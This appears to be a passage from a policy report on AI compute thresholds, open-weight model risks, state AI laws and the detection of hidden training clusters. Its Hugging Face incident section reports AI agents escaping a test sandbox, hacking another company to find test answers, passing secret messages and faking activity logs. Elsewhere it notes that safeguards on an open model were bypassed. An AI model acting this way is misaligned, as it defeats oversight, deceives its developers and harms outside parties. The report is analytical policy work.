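The period could also be shorter than the model implies, or there may be no such period. A developer may not notice everything its AI system can do, and would then lose some of the time to prepare. Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in three days. They worry that similar specialised tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

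### How a lead could protect people

The argument for relying on a lead is quite strong for capabilities that do appear first in the largest models. The large developer can find out what its model can do years before a small group has anything similar. It can then warn governments, which can use the time to tighten controls on laboratory equipment or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would make an attack harder even if the attacker had a capable model.

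The developer can also use its own model for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. When the small group gets X, the defenders have better models and far more chips to run them on. Even if both sides' models became so good that further improvement made little practical difference, the extra chips would still help, because the defenders could run more copies.

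In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. Defenders had a useful head start, but it lasted about four months, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards protecting the software's users.

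More investment in both cyberattack and cyberdefence may eventually favour defenders and make software safer, after a dangerous period in which attackers have the advantage. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple model of cyberattacks in which extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because there are many flaws left to find. With enough effort, defenders find nearly all the flaws and attackers run out of them.

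### Where a lead gives less protection

Some harms depend on how capable the attacker's model is, however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that designs toxic agents. A much better model may still be unable to find a cure, because finding a cure can be harder than making the poison. Even if it found one, people would have to test it, manufacture it and get it to the victims, and a 1,000-fold lead in training compute does little to speed up testing or manufacturing.

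Defence can also be slow even when the defender knows what to do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which relied on fixes that were public before users had them. This complicates the head-start argument, because defenders who use a stronger model to find a flaw and then publish the fix may also help attackers with a weaker model find it. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. The researchers' attempts on Google's Chrome failed, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

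Other defenders are much slower than browser companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Open models can also help defenders. According to the same article, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

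In October 2026, so many serious software flaws came to light that people started calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks reports of overstretched security teams may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to fix the internet. That is reasonable, but security teams would also be overstretched if attackers were getting ahead. We can't tell which is happening from the number of flaws found unless we also know how many of them attackers used first.

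People may not accept what strong defences require. An AI system that protects a power company might need access to the company's most sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation could require monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that companies will build enough defences without being paid to, so governments may have to commission them.

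A lead gives no protection if the leader's own model is the danger. Developers can't safely rely on their most capable models for defence if they can't reliably control them. A careful developer might refuse to deploy such a model, but falling costs would let others build one later. Spending more time on safety could also shrink the careful developer's lead. In this case, the critical period is useful mainly for learning how to control the models or for agreeing with other countries not to build them.

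### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, but they can't always tell a ball's colour in advance, and they can't put one back once it's drawn.

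Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Few countries have built nuclear weapons because doing so takes rare materials and large facilities. But physics might have turned out so that anyone could make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have wanted to use such a weapon whatever the consequences, and it would have taken very few of them to destroy many cities. A government couldn't have prevented this by having more and better bombs.

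The argument depends on how many people have access. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of this kind. If 100 people could make one, the chance that any of them would use it would be about 1 in 10,000. If 10 million people could, about ten of them would use it. Cheaper training could move a dangerous AI capability from the first situation towards the second, even if the largest developers stayed just as far ahead.

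Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at international cooperation. He discusses very intrusive surveillance as one way to prevent such crimes. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

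Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson emphasise the dangers of strong global governance. A government able to watch everyone could become a tyranny that nobody could remove, or it could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Bostrom acknowledges these risks, so the disagreement is largely about how they compare with the risk of a black ball. David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that complexity can itself create catastrophic risk. If so, a civilisation could collapse through many interacting failures, without anyone inventing a terrible weapon.

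Bostrom's example shows that a lead isn't always enough, but it is weak evidence that AI will produce a black ball. Someone who gets instructions for making a pathogen from a model still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. If those obstacles remain, AI is less like an easy nuke. They would matter less for a model that could cause catastrophic harm through computers alone.

### Open and stolen weights

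In the example with two budgets, the small developer had to train its own model, but it wouldn't have to if someone else released theirs. A company with $50 million could reach X after about two years. If it published the weights, the developer with $1 million would have X immediately, more than two and a half years before it could afford to train an equivalent. The critical period therefore ends when the access effect reaches one developer willing to publish.

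Several companies with less money than the leaders already publish their models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the capability index and GPT-5 scores 150, although Kimi's estimated training compute is only about an eleventh of GPT-5's. GPT-5's compute figure is speculative, and Moonshot may have trained Kimi on other models' outputs. Still, Moonshot seems to have reached similar capability with less compute, and its open release made the result available to everyone.

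*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures for the overall gap between open and closed models. Raschka matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

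The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so any measurement of it depends partly on the date. Several earlier open models were also two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are harder to train for because developers haven't seen the questions. Raschka's method also leaves out unreleased models, so a company may have had a capability for months before his count starts, though this extra time helps defenders only if the company tells someone about the capability.

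Government tests of hacking ability give similar results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

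These models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it most resembled. A company can monitor its closed model, ban users or withdraw it, but it can't do this with an open model once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also remove many of the safeguards trained into an open model. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that security partners could test the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other recent open models.

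Theft could end the critical period even sooner. A thief might take a model that its developer had never released, leaving defenders no head start. The theft could also stay secret, so defenders might wrongly think they still had months left. For this reason, Heim and Pilz want governments to encourage or require good information security at large developers. Anyone can download published weights, but stolen weights reach only the thief at first, who may have good reasons not to share them.

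When leading models already have a capability, open release currently matters more than cheaper training for people with few chips, because it gives them that capability years sooner. Preventing small groups from training models would therefore do little to stop them from getting it.

Cheaper training would matter more if developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models and kept the weights secure. A group would then have to train its own model, and the length of the critical period would depend on its budget, its methods and how fast the cost of training fell. An international halt that stopped everyone short of a dangerous level would have the same effect, because there would be no dangerous model to download or steal.

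## How compute thresholds in law have held up

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers must manage catastrophic risks from their models. Their laws are an early test of whether a fixed FLOP threshold can keep identifying the right models as budgets grow and methods improve.

### The numbers in force

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. It must also test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

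Under the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

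California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The legal definition, as given by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that adapts someone else's model is exempt unless it uses that much compute itself. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer could distil a frontier model and stay below the threshold.

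Under SB 53, developers above the compute threshold must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, mainly to publish a high-level transparency report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

No California official can change the threshold without a new law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but the final version only requires the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. In the year between the recommendation and the change, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds at the standard rate.

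The department is responsible for keeping the definition fitted to frontier models. This gives it a reason to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow, even though the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California usually gives them 15 days.

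### Too many models above, too many below

As budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how much compute developers will have and how they will divide it among models of different sizes. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before.

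Those totals include older models that few people will still use, so they would overstate the regulator's workload. But even the low end of the forecast for the 10²⁵ threshold is at least five times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought thresholds were best at picking out.

Efficiency progress causes the opposite failure by letting capable models stay below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI but not DeepSeek's latest. American government tests had found those DeepSeek models far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a weak example of a dangerous model staying below a threshold, since a model can be easy to hijack without being able to do much harm.

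DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released less than two months after GPT-5, scored almost as well on the Artificial Analysis index. It was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. Going by McCandlish's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below California's higher threshold.

Critics of broad regulation see this problem too. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but warns that a fixed threshold can gradually stop matching the capability it was meant to capture.

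Changing the threshold can fix only one of these failures at a time. Raising it to keep the list of models short leaves out more of the efficient ones, and lowering it to include them also adds many models that are no longer remarkable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public sites, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models,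 to look for the answers to the test.

About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that some of them were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible.

OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow was referring to the threshold for a reportable incident, not the compute threshold.

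Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and that the New York and Illinois laws define the term identically. Three of the four require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the hack caused no such harm.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them.

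KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. Lawyers could still argue about whether the hack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

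None of these reasons involves compute. The 10²⁶ threshold could have mattered only if both models were trained with less compute than that, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Even with a threshold of zero, the incident would still have had to meet the same definition.

The law's history supports this conclusion. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, who told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the hack. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. If Wiener is right, the bill's requirements for companies above the threshold would have made the difference.

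The incident showed that even when a compute threshold identifies a developer, the duties that follow may be too narrow. Most other triggers share this weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to toughen the law.

California published a review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists its main recommendations:

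- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It should also be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The incident-reporting recommendation addresses the reason the hack fell outside SB 53. None of the four recommendations would change the compute threshold, though standards for "all" AI companies would presumably also apply to those below it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, leaves open which companies to cover.

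*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due at about the same time, so legislators could change the threshold and the reporting rules together.

### Should the threshold be 10²⁵?

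*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a lower threshold for the United States. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

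Anthropic says it based these figures on its current understanding of what training a potentially dangerous model requires, and it expects that requirement to fall. Its framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

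David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Later, on 30 November, he said that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the large companies they were meant to restrain.

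Sacks is right that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer large. It takes about 290,000 H100-days, which cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and cheaper chips will lower the price further. If compute were the only test, the rules would soon cover many start-ups.

But compute isn't the only test under the June framework. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would be exempt unless it also had large AI revenues or an enormous research budget. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that dropped those conditions or set them low. The conditions also weaken Sacks's claim about what will "eventually" happen, because the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP falls every year while the $500 million revenue test rises with inflation.

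The comparison with 10²⁷ FLOP is also misleading. It may be right for the largest training runs, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the lower threshold could apply to them.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would only delay the problem, by about two years if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls 3-fold a year and by one year if it falls 10-fold. The annual review in Anthropic's framework may therefore matter more than the initial threshold, provided that the agency can act on the review's findings.

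The lower threshold wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack either. Anthropic's framework drops the harm requirement for stolen model weights, but a loss of control still counts only if someone is killed or injured, and the clause on deception closely follows California's.

### A filter that can miss things

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), argues that regulators should use them as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use other evidence to decide what precautions each one needs. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The figure is fairly simple to calculate, outsiders can check it in principle, and a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Because compute costs money, the filter also automatically exempts most universities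 and small companies.

California has adopted much of this reasoning. When its Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, though few measures do well on all three.

Outsiders have found it hard to verify whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold because companies don't publish how much compute they use. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's records could check its compute fairly easily.

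Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are an unsound filter. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023. Better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. She also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

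Her comparison of model sizes overstates the fall in compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on far more text, 15 trillion tokens compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold fall in under a year is still enough to undermine a fixed threshold.

Heim and Koessler could accept most of this, because their filter works as long as the most dangerous models at any given time are among those that used the most compute. Compute doesn't have to rank models from different years. Hooker's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against a law with a fixed threshold than against using compute as a filter.

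If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model may never be examined. The EU can partly remedy such misses because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no similar provision, so a model below 10²⁶ FLOP stays outside the law even if it is clearly dangerous.

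Epoch AI's work on reasoning models raises three problems for compute thresholds: reasoning training, distillation and longer running time. Each can add ability that the FLOP count barely reflects, which makes a threshold more likely to miss a capable model. A low count is therefore poor evidence of safety, yet it is enough to exempt a model under SB 53.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

A threshold could be set relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable and fairly steady number.

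The rule's weakness is that its threshold rises with the largest training runs, even as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also just enough to train a dangerous model. If the largest runs grow 5-fold a year, the threshold will be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the same dangerous model will then need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether the rule covered them, because the threshold would depend on the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret.

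Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, however little compute went into it. Efficiency progress, distillation and better post-training would then not take a dangerous model outside the law's scope.

But someone has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then a thief could steal it or its developer could already be using it internally. The Hugging Face hack happened during a capability test, so testing can be dangerous if the sandbox fails. Good tests are also expensive, and a regulator can't require them for every small model. It would need a cheaper way to choose which models to test, which is a reason to use compute as a filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind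 SB 53, likewise favours combining compute with other measures.

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size or level of research spending. This avoids arguments over how to count each model's compute. It also works for harms that occur before release, as in the Hugging Face case, because the duties can cover everything a company does with its models, including unreleased ones. Arnold and Llerena want governments to know much more about unreleased models, which may be more capable than any the public can use.

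Company size is a poor guide to danger when the required compute is falling, because small developers can increasingly afford the training and a size test exempts them. Such a test could miss a small company that copies last year's methods, and a revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover only the richest of those laboratories.

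A law's coverage therefore depends heavily on how it combines its tests. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one, which protects small companies but exempts them no matter how dangerous their models are. A law that applied to anyone who met either a compute threshold or a capability threshold would leave fewer gaps and cover more developers. It would still depend on developers coming forward or being found, and a group hiding its training run would try to avoid both.

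## Finding unreported training runs as they shrink

A developer that hides its training run still needs chips, electricity, cooling, money and staff, but a smaller cluster leaves less evidence of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assess which signs remain as clusters shrink. The table applies their findings to five cluster sizes.

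| Cluster | Power | Cost of chips | Satellite images | Electricity records | Chip sales records | Financial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H100s | 30–36 MW | $940 million | Reliable | Visible, but some factories look similar | Very useful | Hard to miss |
| 1,000 H100s | 1–1.2 MW | $31 million | Doubtful | Similar to a large hospital | Very useful | A large purchase for most organisations |
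| 100 H100s | 100–120 kW | $3 million | No clear sign | One of millions of similar customers | Useful but incomplete | An ordinary business purchase |
| 16 H100s | 16–19 kW | $500,000 | No clear sign | No clear sign | Useful but incomplete | An ordinary business purchase |
| One gaming card | Under 1 kW | Under $2,500 | None | None | None | None |

The costs are scaled up from a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and leave out buildings and networking. The entries for financial records are inferred from the size of the purchase.

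### Why detection fails below about 10,000 chips

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would be unusual. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

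The evidence for a cutoff near 10,000 chips is thin and comes largely from one image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also warn that a state that tried hard could hide even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Sales records can help find much smaller clusters because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

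Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the low figure is more than three times the 29,000 chips needed to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, although the smuggled chips presumably have many owners.

Technicians, builders and researchers are another source of evidence, since they may report a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts may also know about a secret data centre. It also says that inspectors would probably struggle to find a well-hidden site with strict secrecy.

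Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of known chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the required compute falls. An inspector can watch a known chip in a cluster of any size, but has to search a growing number of ordinary buildings for a hidden one.

### A limit on training and a limit on chips

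The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is the most detailed attempt to deal with this problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher, the lead author, also made the catch-up estimates discussed earlier, and Barnett is a co-author.

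The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

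People could keep using existing models, including those above the new limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow.

The chip limit backs up the training limits, because inspectors can't check what happens on a cluster they don't know about. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

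The arithmetic is correct. It assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training runs at half that speed. Sixteen chips would then do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 731 days, to reach 10²⁴. These assumptions are cautious, because H100s typically sustain only 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in large runs. At that speed, the same cluster would need 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

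The chip limit is less effective at enforcing the rule on existing models. At the faster speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. They don't have enough memory to train the largest open models in the usual way, which gives some protection, but many smaller models would fit.

The two limits also match only while 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a dangerous model. Suppose that amount is just short of enough when the agreement starts. If efficiency triples each year, a model that would have taken 16 H100s two years to train takes eight months a year later, and less than three months a year after that. Scher and colleagues planned around that factor of 3, but Scher's own forecast for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, which would cut the time to five weeks after one year.

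Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found one that would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that would ban it above 10²⁷. The highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest, which equals more than six years of efficiency progress at threefold a year. The limits differ mostly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

### How long a scheme lasts

A monitoring scheme stops working when an unmonitored cluster can train a dangerous model. The earlier formula for how long a small group must wait also gives the time until then:

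T = ln(C / U) / ln g

C is the compute needed to train a dangerous model today, and U is the compute an unmonitored cluster can supply in the longest training run its owner would attempt.

U depends on what inspectors can find, not on the legal limit. Suppose the law allows only 16 unmonitored chips but inspectors often miss clusters of up to 1,000. In a year, 1,000 H100s supply about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 7.9 before 1,000 chips could train it in a year. With g = 3, that takes ln 7.9 / ln 3, or 1.9 years. If inspectors could miss a cluster of 10,000, the scheme would already have failed, because that cluster could finish the run in about 290 days.

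Better detection would help, but the benefit shrinks as efficiency progress gets faster:

| Annual efficiency factor | Scheme lasts, if inspectors miss up to 1,000 H100s | Scheme lasts, if they miss up to 100 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.6 years | 5.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 11 months | 1.9 years | 12 months |
| 20 | 8 months | 1.5 years | 9 months |
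| 60 | 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |

Cutting the size of undetected clusters tenfold adds ln 10 / ln g years, however strict the scheme was before. Each further tenfold cut is harder to achieve, because inspectors have to look for smaller clusters among many more buildings.

Slowing efficiency progress instead stretches the whole period. If restrictions on research reduced g from 3 to 1.5, the scheme that lasts 4.0 years would last 10.8. That is why most of the argument over long agreements is about whether governments can slow the research.

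The formula leaves out the obstacles described earlier, such as the need for good data and for chips to run experiments, which would make a scheme last longer. Methods for training one model across many separate sites would make the scheme fail sooner.

An agreement could also break down before any hidden cluster was large enough to train dangerous AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarted would catch up. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, and both would have to pay for closer monitoring.

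Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through an example in which one country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

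The exact figures in months mean little, since Gan assumed the values that the countries place on cooperation and on winning a race. But their sensitivity to monitoring costs is worrying, because Gan's example keeps those costs fixed, whereas more efficient training would raise them by forcing inspectors to search for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues' agreement could partly address this by capping chip production, which would slow the build-up of chips during the pause.

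### Losses that governments can't reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse 15 developments that could take away their option to restrain AI later. Countries that refuse inspections can change their minds, for example, but chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover. He rates continued efficiency progress as "almost impossible" to reverse.

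The rating makes sense for published methods, because a government can buy back or seize chips but can't make researchers forget how to train a model with a third of the compute. Every year of progress before an agreement permanently reduces the size of the cluster that inspectors would have to find. The rating is less convincing for methods that only one company knows, because governments could still protect them before they leak, and good security might keep them from spreading.

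Barnett gives the same rating to creating a catastrophically dangerous model. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many versions along the way, so even an honest developer couldn't prove to a suspicious rival that it had deleted every copy.

Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI chips, as well as what they train on them. Barnett thinks they would at least need to watch everything the developer ran and look for signs that someone had taken the weights. That might still fail, because the theft could have happened before monitoring began. If the weights became public, governments would have to control every cluster able to run them, many of which would be too small for any scheme to track.

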